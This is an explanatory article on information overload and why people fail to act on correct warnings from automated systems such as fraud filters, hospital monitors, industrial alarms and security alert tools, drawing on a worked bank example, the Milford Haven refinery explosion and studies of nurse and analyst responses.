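# Cognitive overload and the failure to act on information from automated systems

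## What it means to be overloaded by information from a machine

Cognitive overload occurs when incoming information demands more processing time or effort than the people receiving it have available. Researchers in psychology and management have studied it since about 1960, mostly as a cause of poor decisions. It matters for automated systems that detect problems, such as fraud filters, patient monitors and industrial alarms, because these systems can produce warnings faster than anyone can check them. Overload may explain why people fail to act on a correct warning, but people also disregard warnings because earlier ones proved false, because the message is hard to interpret, or because nobody in the organisation has the job of responding.

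### A bank with 210 flags a day

A hypothetical bank's software screens 10,000 payments a day, 10 of them fraudulent. It flags all 10, along with 200 legitimate payments, so the bank's only reviewer receives 210 flags. She needs 5 minutes to review each one properly, which means checking the account's history, comparing the payment with earlier ones and perhaps telephoning the customer. She has 420 minutes a day for this work.

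An alert is any message from an automated system that is meant to draw a person's attention, including flags, alarms and reminders. An alert raised when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and the reviewer receives 200 of these a day. The predictive value of the alerts is the share that are real, which here is 10 of 210, or 4.8%.

Even good software can have a predictive value this low. The bank's system catches every fraud and wrongly flags only about 2% of honest payments. But honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even this small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent and the error rate stayed the same, the software would raise about 298 flags, and about a third would be correct.

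Information load is the processing time or effort that incoming information requires in a given period. The reviewer receives 210 flags a day that take 5 minutes each, so her load is 1,050 minutes. Capacity is the time or effort available in that period. She has 420 minutes, so her load is 2.5 times her capacity and she is overloaded. If she spends 5 minutes on each flag, she reviews 84 and leaves 126 unopened, and with no way to tell which to open first, she will find on average 4 of the 10 frauds. If she opens all 210, she has 2 minutes for each, and her success depends on how much she can establish in that time.

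A daily average can hide shorter periods of overload. On a quiet day with 60 flags, the reviewer needs only 300 minutes. But if 30 of those flags arrive within one hour and need an answer within it, she has 150 minutes of work to do in 60 minutes.

Overload in this sense is a proposed cause, and investigators can check whether it was present. Suppose 50 flags arrive evenly over the day and take 250 minutes to review. If the reviewer still lets a fraudulent payment through, a shortage of time does not explain it. The common phrase "alert fatigue" is looser because it describes people responding less to alerts after receiving many of them, without specifying the cause.

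### Four steps from an alert to a response

People can miss a single fraud in several ways. Karl Deutsch, a Harvard professor of government, divided attention into separate operations at a 1971 session on information and organisations. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) lists them as recognising what deserves attention, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying the response out, and learning from the result. For one alert, the list can be shortened to noticing it, understanding it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

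A reviewer fails to notice the flag on a fraudulent payment when it is among the 126 she never opens. She can also miss it in a short queue if she is looking at another screen. She fails to understand the flag if she opens it, finds only a risk score and cannot tell what about the payment prompted it. She may also understand that the money is going to a new account abroad but wrongly decide that the customer is on holiday. Or she may decide to block the payment but fail to stop it because the money has already left, only a manager can authorise a block, or her request is waiting in another department's inbox.

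The customer loses the same money in each case, so counting missed warnings is of little use in finding the causes. A second reviewer would help with unopened flags, but not when nobody present has the authority to make a block. Overload can also cause failures at more than one step. A reviewer who allows 2 minutes per flag may open every flag but misunderstand many.

An override is a person's decision to dismiss an alert or reject a system's recommendation. The reviewer's override is justified when she releases one of the 200 honest payments and harmful when she releases one of the 10 frauds. Both kinds look the same in the bank's records until a customer complains.

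Override rates are therefore a poor measure of how well people respond. A perfect reviewer with unlimited time would dismiss 200 of the 210 flags, or 95%, while a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would have a rate of 100% and stop no fraud. Flags that an overloaded reviewer never opens should be left out of the rate because she has made no decision about them, but the payments behind them may still go through.

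### How the idea developed

The phrase "information overload" grew out of "sensory overload". An article in KMWorld (2010) traces "sensory overload" to a paper Donald B. Lindsley gave at a Harvard Medical School conference in June 1958, the earliest use its author could find. In 1966 *The Nation* still introduced that phrase to readers as new. In a 1960 article on information input overload and mental illness, the American psychologist James Grier Miller treated the human being as a communication channel with a limited capacity that too much input could exceed. Bertram Gross used the term "information overload" in his 1964 book *The Managing of Organizations*.

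Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* popularized the term "information overload." Toffler distinguished overstimulation of the senses from overstimulation of thinking and of deciding, and he used the term for the effect on thinking. He gave the example of a factory worker who presses a button whenever a red toy block passes on a conveyor belt. When the belt runs too fast, the worker starts to miss blocks. Keeping up is harder if he has to watch for a yellow block followed by two reds and a green, and harder still if he must also choose among several buttons. Load thus depends on the number of items and the work each one requires, as in the bank's 210 × 5.

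Toffler could point to laboratory experiments in which people's performance broke down when they worked at a forced pace. He also suggested that overload might be connected with the collapse of exhausted soldiers and, following Miller, with schizophrenia, but the experiments do not establish those connections.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the surrounding passage, which begins with a neighbour's rabbits. Whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is. In the same way, 210 flags are too many for one reviewer but manageable for five.

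Simon concluded from this that a new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it produces. Whether the bank's software meets this condition depends on how the bank reviewed payments before. If staff once reviewed all 10,000 payments by hand at 5 minutes each, the job took 50,000 minutes a day, the full time of about 119 reviewers, and the software has removed 98% of it. If nobody reviewed payments before, the software has created 1,050 minutes of daily work. That work may be well worth doing, but the bank has to find staff time for it.

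### What the reviews mean by overload

The term still has no standard definition. In *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, Eppler and Mengis (2003) surveyed 97 management research articles and set out seven definitions. In the one they call classic, overload occurs when information-processing requirements exceed capacity, and researchers can express both in terms of the time available. The bank's arithmetic follows this definition.

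Other definitions in their survey place overload at the peak of an inverted U-shaped curve, where additional information stops improving people's decisions and starts making them worse. Eppler and Mengis regard this pattern as confirmed, though they also report that the early consumer studies contradicted one another, partly because of problems with their methods. Other researchers count people as overloaded when they feel stressed or confused, or judge that they have more information than they can use. These researchers mostly rely on interviews and surveys, while others run experiments.

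The same person can be overloaded under one definition and not under another. A reviewer with 1,050 minutes of work might click through all her flags in an hour and feel calm, while a new colleague with 300 minutes of work might feel swamped because every case is unfamiliar. *Dealing with information overload* (Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti, 2023) cites a representative German survey in which 22.5% of respondents named information overload as one of their most frequent stressors. The survey measured how many people felt overloaded, but it cannot establish how many of them had more to process than their time allowed.

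Roetzel (2018), in *Information overload in the information age*, distinguishes cognitive limits from limits on resources such as time and budget. In his example, an auditor may be able to read every expense voucher and account statement and still find the quantity overwhelming, or there may be too many documents for the audit team to read, however clear each one is. The bank's reviewer is mainly in the second position, since she can handle any single flag but doesn't have time for 210 in a day. Roetzel observes that the literature has concentrated on cognitive limits and that research modelling a plain shortage of resources was lacking. Laboratory findings about people who struggle with complicated material may therefore not reliably apply to people with long queues of simple material.

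His own definition counts people as overloaded when the information they face inhibits their ability to find the best decision. This makes worse decisions part of what "overload" means, so researchers using it could not discover that overload leads to worse decisions, or that some people with too much to do cope well. Arnold and colleagues, who reviewed 87 publications on ways of dealing with overload and also found no single accepted definition, quote a similar one, in which people can no longer process the information efficiently without stress, errors or other problems. They also connect overload with the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment.

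Comparing the minutes needed with the minutes available avoids that circle, because the bank can calculate both without knowing how many frauds got through. But the measure is crude. Eppler and Mengis include novelty, ambiguity and complexity among the characteristics of information that can add to overload, and a five-minute average hides how flags differ in these respects. They also cite work from the 1960s which held that a fairly high load can raise a person's capacity, up to a point. A reviewer may work faster on a busy day, and she may judge some flags just as well.

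### The reviewer, the team and the bank

The reviewer is overloaded, with 1,050 minutes of work and 420 minutes to do it in. Suppose the bank employs three reviewers, who together have 1,260 minutes. If they divide the flags evenly, each reviews 70 in 350 minutes and the team is not overloaded. But if all three start at the top of the same list without marking what they have done, they review the same 84 flags and leave 126 unopened, as one reviewer would. Dividing the work also takes time. The team has 210 minutes to spare, or 1 minute per flag, for handing over cases and consulting one another. If coordination takes longer than that, the team becomes overloaded even though it has enough time for the reviews themselves.

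The bank as a whole may employ plenty of people who could review flags but have assigned them to other work, so that only one office is short of reviewers. Or the reviewers may keep up with their queue and report a pattern of fraud to managers who have no time to read the report. Simon described a similar problem at a foreign office. Its teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. In the extract that Caulfield gives, Simon remarks that apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister and the other recipients could process the larger volume.

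The level of analysis is the unit whose load, capacity and response researchers study, such as an individual, a team or a firm. The levels affect one another. Galbraith's 1974 paper *Organization Design* used Simon's account of cognitive limits to trace what those limits imply for how organisations arrange their work. Eppler and Mengis give examples of how organisations affect individuals. Centralisation can create bottlenecks, while common procedures can reduce how much people have to process. Even so, a diagnosis at one level may be wrong at another. Two extra reviewers would clear the bank's queue but would not give its managers more time to read what the reviewers found.

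There are several competing explanations for why people fail to act on a correct warning. The limited-capacity explanation is that people receive more information than they have the time or mental resources to process, so some warnings get too little attention or none. The learned-expectations explanation is that people respond less because experience has taught them that most alerts do not matter, as in the cry-wolf effect, where earlier alerts were false. A third explanation is that the way the warning is presented obscures its meaning or urgency. The team-level explanation is that members who could each have caught the warning divide their work or share what they know in a way that makes the team miss it. The firm-level explanation is that someone in the firm has the warning, but priorities, incentives or reporting lines keep it from the people who could act.

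## The explanation from limited capacity

When people have more to process than they have time for, they will miss some correct warnings, however careful and willing they are. The bank's reviewer leaves 126 flags unopened even on a day when she makes no mistakes. Lack of time is enough to explain this, but people also have mental limits that can make a single difficult flag too much to handle, and several of these limits tighten when work arrives quickly.

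### Limits on memory and attention

The psychologist George Miller argued in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) that people can identify only a few values of a quality such as pitch when they have nothing to compare it with. Taylor's *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload* (1971) describes an experiment by Irwin Pollack in which a listener could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another, but still only five when Pollack mixed the two sets. A control room that gave each of 20 faults its own tone would therefore confuse its operators, even if they could easily hear the difference between any two tones played together.

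Miller's better-known limit concerns immediate memory. Most adults can repeat a list of about seven random digits or words. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put the underlying limit nearer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. The limit applies to "chunks", units that a person already knows as a whole. A new reviewer who sees a first-time payee, a foreign account, a changed telephone number, a login at 3 a.m. and an unusually large sum has five things to remember. An experienced reviewer may see a single thing, a stolen account. Her capacity is larger because she has learned the pattern, and she may also need less than 5 minutes.

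People also have trouble making two decisions at once. In a standard experiment, they press one key to identify a tone and another to identify a letter. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer they take to identify the letter, as though the second decision had to wait for the first. Taylor reports experiments in which two voices asked a listener different questions at once. Listeners generally answered well if they were told beforehand which voice to answer, and badly if they were told afterwards. The sound was the same in both cases, so Donald Broadbent, the British psychologist who developed this line of research, concluded that the limit lay in the brain's central processing rather than mainly in the senses. A reviewer who opens a second flag while questioning a customer about the first is likely to handle one of them badly.

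Even a single decision takes longer when it has more possible answers. In 1952 W. E. Hick arranged ten lamps in a rough circle and gave people a key for each. He found that reaction time followed the formula t = b log(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant. By this formula, going from 3 lamps to 7 adds as much time as going from 1 to 3. But practice can remove the effect. In an experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades, cited by Taylor, people were at first slower with four lights than with two, but were equally fast after enough practice. Broadbent also found that people could deal with two messages together if each carried little information. These results suggest that capacity is limited, but that a bank could not look up a fixed number for it.

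Stress reduces people's capacity further. In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people under stress use fewer of the cues around them and lose the peripheral ones first. This may help someone whose task is in the centre of the screen, but it is dangerous when the important alarm is on another panel. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, apply the idea to submarine crew who monitor computer security alerts alongside their other duties. Their load is highest when the boat is near the surface in crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion could do the most damage. The researchers propose estimating load from the boat's depth, nearby contacts and manoeuvres, and sending crew fewer low-value alerts when it is high. They have not yet tested whether those measurements predict how well crew review alerts.

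### Performance as load rises

Limited capacity by itself implies only that performance stops improving as input increases. A reviewer who can handle 84 flags should handle 84 whether 100 arrive or 1,000. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that too much input makes people perform worse than they would with less.

The psychologist James G. Miller, whose 1960 article treated people as communication channels, predicted that output would rise with input, level off at capacity and then fall. His evidence included a 1957 experiment in which Alluisi, Muller and Fitts showed people numerals at increasing speed. As errors multiplied, the amount of information people passed on correctly levelled off and then declined. Miller's research group reviewed more than a thousand articles and concluded that scientists kept rediscovering the same curve under different names, in nerve cells, individuals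 and groups. In one study, a cat's motor neuron fired once for every electrical pulse at up to 28 pulses a second, but only for every second pulse at 42 and every fourth at 91.

Similar curves can have different causes. A nerve cell needs time to recover between pulses, while a clerk may fall behind because the files are confusing. Taylor points out that even if the same signal kept repeating, leaving nothing to decide, people would eventually fail to keep up because their hands can move only so fast. In 1968 Donald Laming objected to the way psychologists had applied the mathematical idea of channel capacity to experiments on reaction time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had defined channel capacity for messages of any length in the best possible code, whereas people in these experiments had to answer one signal at a time in a code the experimenter chose. Taylor concludes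 from this that Miller's hypothesis, as Miller worded it, rests on a misunderstanding. Laming's objection undermines the attempt to measure a person's capacity in bits per second, but people still made more errors as the numerals came faster.

Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert made a related claim about more complicated decisions in *Human Information Processing* (1967). They held that as people receive more information, they combine more of it in their decisions up to a peak, and less after that. This is the origin of the inverted U. In the definition that Eppler and Mengis trace to the book, overload begins when the amount of information a person combines starts to decline, but their own diagram of the curve shows the accuracy of decisions instead. The two measures can differ, since a reviewer who ignores most of a customer's file and looks only at the payee may still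 be right.

The evidence for the inverted U was mixed, although Eppler and Mengis consider it confirmed. Higher loads led to worse decisions in some experiments with groups, but in others accuracy increased, or output rose and then levelled off without falling. Clinical psychologists who received more information about a patient usually predicted as accurately as before or better, though they had no time limit. The inverted U is also hard to refute, because anyone who finds only improvement can suppose that the load never reached the peak. A fair test requires researchers to predict where the peak will be before they run the experiment.

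For the bank, the inverted U mostly concerns how much the reviewer should see about each payment. Her main difficulty is the number of payments, and there the weaker claim, that output levels off, is enough, because she will miss frauds even if her output stays at 84 flags a day and never falls.

### Seven responses to overload

James Miller also listed seven ways in which people and organisations respond to more input than they can handle:

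- Omission is leaving some of the input unprocessed. During a burst of alarms, a control-room operator never reads the ones that scroll off the screen.
- Error is processing it wrongly, as when a hurried operator reads a falling pressure as a rising one.
- Queuing is putting work off until a quieter time. An insurance clerk leaves the morning's claims for the afternoon.
- Filtering is dealing with some kinds of input and neglecting others, as when an operator answers only the alarms marked "high priority".
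- Approximation is responding less precisely. A clerk who should sort complaints into ten categories puts them all under "urgent" or "other".
- Using multiple channels means dividing the input, for instance by having a second operator take over half the plant.
- Escape is leaving the situation or cutting off the input, as when someone switches off the alarm horn or mutes their email.

Some of these are sensible ways to manage a busy hour. Queuing works if a quiet period follows. But the bank's reviewer falls 126 flags further behind every day, so after a five-day week she has 630 flags waiting, or seven and a half days of work, and most of the stolen money is gone. Filtering works if she can tell which flags to keep. If she opens only those for large sums, she will miss a thief who takes many small sums. Multiple channels add capacity but need coordinating.

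An investigator cannot infer overload from these responses alone. Taylor observes that people constantly omit, filter and simplify as part of normal perception. Even an operator who gets three alarms an hour may ignore the low-priority ones, because the plant's rules allow it or because those alarms have never mattered. To blame overload, the investigator has to show that the operator responds this way more often as the load rises.

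### 84 flags at five minutes or 210 at two

The reviewer can spend 5 minutes on each of 84 flags and leave the rest (omission), or spend 2 minutes on each of the 210 flags (approximation). If she picks the 84 flags at random and always recognises a fraud in 5 minutes, omission stops 4 of the 10 frauds on average. Approximation stops an average of 10 × p, where p is the chance that she recognises a fraud in 2 minutes, so it is better when p is above 40%. If she recognises only 90% of frauds in 5 minutes, the threshold falls to 36%.

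She can also choose something in between. Let d(t) be the chance that she recognises a fraud in a review of t minutes, where t is at least 2. In 420 minutes she opens 420/t of the 210 flags, so she stops on average

10 × (420/t) / 210 × d(t) = 20 × d(t)/t

frauds a day. Her best review time is the one with the highest d(t)/t, the chance of recognition per minute spent. If d(2) is 35%, d(3) is 70% and d(5) is 100%, she will stop 3.5 frauds at 2 minutes, about 4.7 at 3 minutes and 4 at 5 minutes. The best choice thus depends on how soon the useful evidence appears. If most frauds are obvious from the payee's history, she should be quick. If only a telephone call to the customer settles the matter, two minutes may be worth almost nothing.

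The 40% figure counts only the frauds she stops. With less time, she may also block honest payments. If she wrongly blocks 10% of the 200 honest payments, 20 customers will have a payment refused, and the bank may prefer to catch fewer frauds. Whichever method she uses, she cannot stop all 10 frauds unless she can recognise each one in 2 minutes.

The reviewer's real capacity is probably smaller than 420 minutes, because other information takes up part of her day. Sbaffi, Walton and colleagues (2020), in *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians*, surveyed doctors in four NHS trusts in northern England and received 101 complete responses, from 38% of those invited. On a scale from 1 to 7, the doctors rated the effect of information overload on their work at 5.1 on average. They rated the expectation of constant availability highest among its sources, at 5.4, followed by email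 at 4.9. Like the German survey of stressors, this one measured only how people felt, but it shows that unrelated messages may leave people short of time for alerts. If the bank's reviewer spends an hour a day on email, she can review only 72 flags and will find 3.4 frauds on average.

Unprocessed alerts are common in computer security. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The bank's reviewer leaves a similar share, 60%. But according to the same report, 83% of alerts were false alarms, so analysts may have left many alone because they expected them to be false. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare people's responses at different loads, as some have done in clinics.

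### Milford Haven

The best-known industrial case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators tried to keep part of it running. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The blast and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

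The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion and found that the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the last 11 minutes before it. Even if they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than 5 seconds per alarm on average. HSE also found that warnings of the developing problem were lost among the other alarms, many of them unnecessary.

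Industrial guidance written since then allows far fewer. Publication 191, a standard guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, considers an average of one alarm every 10 minutes very likely to be acceptable for an operator in normal running, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. It treats up to 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major disturbance as manageable, and more than 100 as definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly defines an "alarm flood" as beginning when an operator receives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. At Milford Haven the rate was about 250 in 10 minutes, or 125 for each operator. These limits are engineering judgements, and an operator might cope with 12 simple alarms or fail with 6 confusing ones.

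Nobody could have responded properly to 275 alarms in 11 minutes, so the case shows that a real warning system can produce more alarms than people can handle. But the number of alarms was only one of the causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says the excessive number of alarms made the response less effective, and also lists the false valve reading, screens without an overview of the process, and the decision to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. With a tenth of the alarms, the display would still have shown the operators an open valve when it was shut. The alarms in the final 11 minutes also cannot explain decisions the operators made hours earlier, although a long and stressful morning may.

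### Do people stop before they are overloaded?

Operators in an alarm flood cannot control how many alarms they receive. In most other settings people can stop reading, and an objection from research on shopping was based on this.

In experiments published in 1974, Jacob Jacoby and his colleagues varied how many brands they told consumers about and how many facts they gave about each. They checked how often people chose the brand that best fitted preferences they had stated earlier. Jacoby concluded that beyond a certain amount of information people chose worse, even though they felt more satisfied with their choice. Critics replied that this success rate can fall as brands are added even if people use the information better, because someone choosing at random will pick the best of 4 brands 25% of the time but the best of 12 only about 8% of the time. When researchers reanalysed the data,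 they found that more information had generally led to better choices. Keller and Staelin revived the claim in 1987 by separating the quantity of information from its quality, but other researchers disputed their statistics too.

By then, Jacoby had changed his emphasis. In *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984), he accepted that experimenters can overload consumers but held that consumers seldom overload themselves, because they choose which information to look at and stop well before they reach their limit. Library users behave similarly. Wiberley and Daugherty point out in *Users' Persistence in Scanning Lists of References* that people can usually abandon a search without penalty, so an overly long list may lead them to stop looking.

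The objection is a good one against the idea that too much information overwhelms a person's mind, but it is weaker against the idea that people run out of time. The consumers in these experiments could take as long as they liked, so the experiments tested whether people can cope with a lot of information about one choice, not whether they can make 210 choices in seven hours. If the reviewer stops after 84 flags, before she becomes confused, the other 126 still need 630 minutes that she does not have. In Miller's terms, stopping is a form of omission or escape.

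Stopping early does a shopper little harm because any good brand will do. If 4 of 12 brands are good and she looks at 4 of them at random, she has an 86% chance of seeing at least one good one. The reviewer needs to find all 10 frauds, because each one she misses harms a different customer. If she opens 84 flags at random, she has a 40% chance of finding any particular fraud and about a 1 in 13,000 chance of finding all 10. A shopper who buys a bad detergent finds out in a week, but the reviewer gets no sign that she stopped too soon, because an unopened flag looks the same whether the payment was honest or stolen.

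How many frauds she misses depends on the order in which she opens the flags. If the software ranked them well enough to put all 10 frauds in the first 84, she could stop there and miss none. If she ranks them herself, by what has usually mattered in the past, she will do well against familiar frauds but badly against a new kind, because she has no earlier cases of it to go by.

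## The explanation from learned expectations

A reviewer who has enough time may still leave flags unopened because opening them has rarely led to anything. Suppose only 50 flags arrive one day, few enough for her to review them all. Over the past two weeks she has opened several hundred flags, and about 19 in 20 concerned honest payments. She opens 20 of the new ones, finds nothing, closes the other 30 unread and uses the spare time to catch up on paperwork, so adding a second reviewer would not help.

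People have to ignore most of what they could check. Drivers do not inspect their brakes before every journey, and few people go outside when a neighbour's car alarm sounds. People learn from repeated false alarms to pay less attention to later ones. This cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, in which the villagers had plenty of time to respond but had learned to expect a false alarm. People can also learn from experience that a system is nearly always right, and then they stop checking its results.

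Desensitisation differs from learned expectations because people could tire of an alert they had seen many times even if it had always been true. Researchers have tried to distinguish these causes in studies of clinical alerts and of approval prompts, which ask a person to permit an automated system's next action.

### When a check is worth making

Someone who weighs the costs and benefits of checking will check when

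p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check reveals a problem, L is the loss it would avoid, as the checker experiences that loss, and c is the cost of checking. All three depend on the person. She knows p only from experience. L is her own share of the harm, such as blame from her manager or sympathy for the customer, and it may be much smaller than the sum stolen. The cost c includes effort and boredom as well as anything else she could have done with the time.

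The bank's reviewer can measure L and c in minutes of her own time. A check takes 5 minutes and p is 10/210, so she opens 21 flags, on average, for each fraud she finds, which takes 105 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile if she values stopping a fraud at more than 105 minutes. If she values it at a whole working day, an average flag is worth 20 minutes and she should open as many as she can, but if she values it at an hour, an average flag is worth less than 3 minutes and she should open none.

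The rule therefore implies answering either all or none of the alerts that look alike. People in laboratory studies often don't do this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did this would open 10 of the 210 flags and find about one fraud every two days. That is a poor policy whatever she thinks a fraud is worth, because if one flag is worth opening, so are the others like it. So people may respond less because of what they have learned, but not in the way that would serve them best.

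### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The reviewer's p is low because fraud is rare. Let b be the share of payments that are fraudulent, h the share of frauds that the software flags, and f the share of honest payments that it flags by mistake. The predictive value is then

p = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

At the bank, b is 0.1%, h is 100% and f is 200/9,990, or about 2%, which gives a p of 4.8%.

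The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the software examines a payment, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. The software is about 50 times as likely to flag a fraudulent payment as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to about 50 to 999, or 1 to 20. The flag is strong evidence of fraud, but fraud was so unlikely beforehand that the payment is still probably honest.

For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,990 honest payments, so its error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.1%. The bank could instead set the software to flag fewer payments, but then it would probably miss some frauds. If it flagged 8 frauds and 32 honest payments, p would rise to 20%, but two frauds a day would go unflagged. Designers of safety systems usually prefer to accept the false alarms.

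Real systems can have a predictive value as low as the bank's. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a study by Lawless, who counted 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit over a week. Of these, 119, or 5.5%, led to a change in treatment. Another 68% were false, and staff had set off the rest while handling the patient or the equipment. Computer security is more extreme. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million alerts from four years at one security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for intruders. In the same period the centre knew of 11 successful attacks, about one for every 10 million alerts. This ratio understates the predictive value, because one attack can set off many alerts and analysts also want to know about attacks that fail. Even so, an analyst could work there for months without seeing an alert that mattered.

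### Alarms in intensive care

The most thorough count of hospital alarms comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco, with 77 beds and 461 patients, throughout March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every 8 minutes.

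Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six kinds that signal a disturbed heart rhythm, and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the figure may not describe a typical patient. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 95% of those for accelerated ventricular rhythm. The guidelines recommend no treatment for the latter, so nurses did not need to act even when the alarm was true.

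True alarms can be useless in other cases too. Ventricular tachycardia is a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but doctors do not usually treat episodes shorter than 30 seconds. The monitors raised 3,527 alarms for it, excluding 334 true alarms from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Of the 3,527 alarms, 168 were true and 12 were for episodes of 30 seconds or more. A nurse would have had to answer about 290 alarms for each one that called for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died.

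Drew and colleagues counted alarms without measuring how nurses responded to them. They describe a death that the press reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest and nobody on the unit remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but the nurses might have stopped expecting the alarms to matter or been too busy to notice them.

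In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured nurses' responses directly by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87% of alarms about patients' conditions were non-actionable in intensive care, and 99% were on the ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

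| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, observed median (minutes) | Intensive care, model estimate (minutes) | Ward, observed median (minutes) | Ward, model estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The statistical model estimates a steady rise in response time in both places, but the observed medians on the ward do not show one. The slowdown there was in the slowest responses. After fewer than 30 non-actionable alarms, nurses answered three-quarters of alarms within 18 minutes. After 80 or more, they took 58 minutes to answer the same share, although they still answered half within about 8 minutes.

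These results fit the cry-wolf effect but do not establish it. A patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be sicker and need more care, which leaves the nurse less time for each alarm. The nurse may also have just left the room and know why the monitor keeps sounding. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they name both as alternative explanations.

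A larger study at the same hospital gave better evidence of how nurses choose which alarms to answer. The researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or 1 in 235, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the nurses answered the actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. Fifty alarms is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the nurses could predict fairly well which alarms mattered from the kind of alarm and what they knew about the child, so in terms of the checking rule they had a separate p for each alarm.

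Other results from that study are mixed. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, as they would if it takes time to learn that most alarms do not matter. Nurses responded more slowly when the child's family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call if something was wrong. But nurses with only one patient also responded faster, which fits limited capacity. Nurses slowed down a little with each hour of the shift, which either tiredness or a growing number of false alarms could explain.

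A nurse can sort alarms by waiting to see which ones stop. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which stopped within 30 seconds. A nurse who waits half a minute before getting up avoids most of the trips but reaches the babies with lasting problems half a minute late. Avoiding trips matters to her because responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. She learns what to expect from the same alarms that add to her load, so researchers cannot separate the two explanations using hospital counts alone.

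### Security analysts who still have to look

Analysts in security operations centres have similar complaints. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven centres in Britain, Bulgaria and India. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. One respondent estimated that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

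The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of his own centre, and he added that "we still have to look at them". In most of those alerts, the software had correctly detected something that had an innocent explanation. The analysts call these "benign triggers" and distinguish them from false alarms in the narrow sense, when the software has misread the data. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that an attacker can use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the alarm off, because it also detected real attacks.

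A benign trigger wastes as much of the analyst's time as a misreading and lowers p by the same amount. Better detection software would not remove benign triggers, because to recognise one the analyst needs to know what the company sells and which of its odd-looking activities are normal. In one public-sector centre, analysts investigated a huge burst of unfamiliar network traffic and discovered that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

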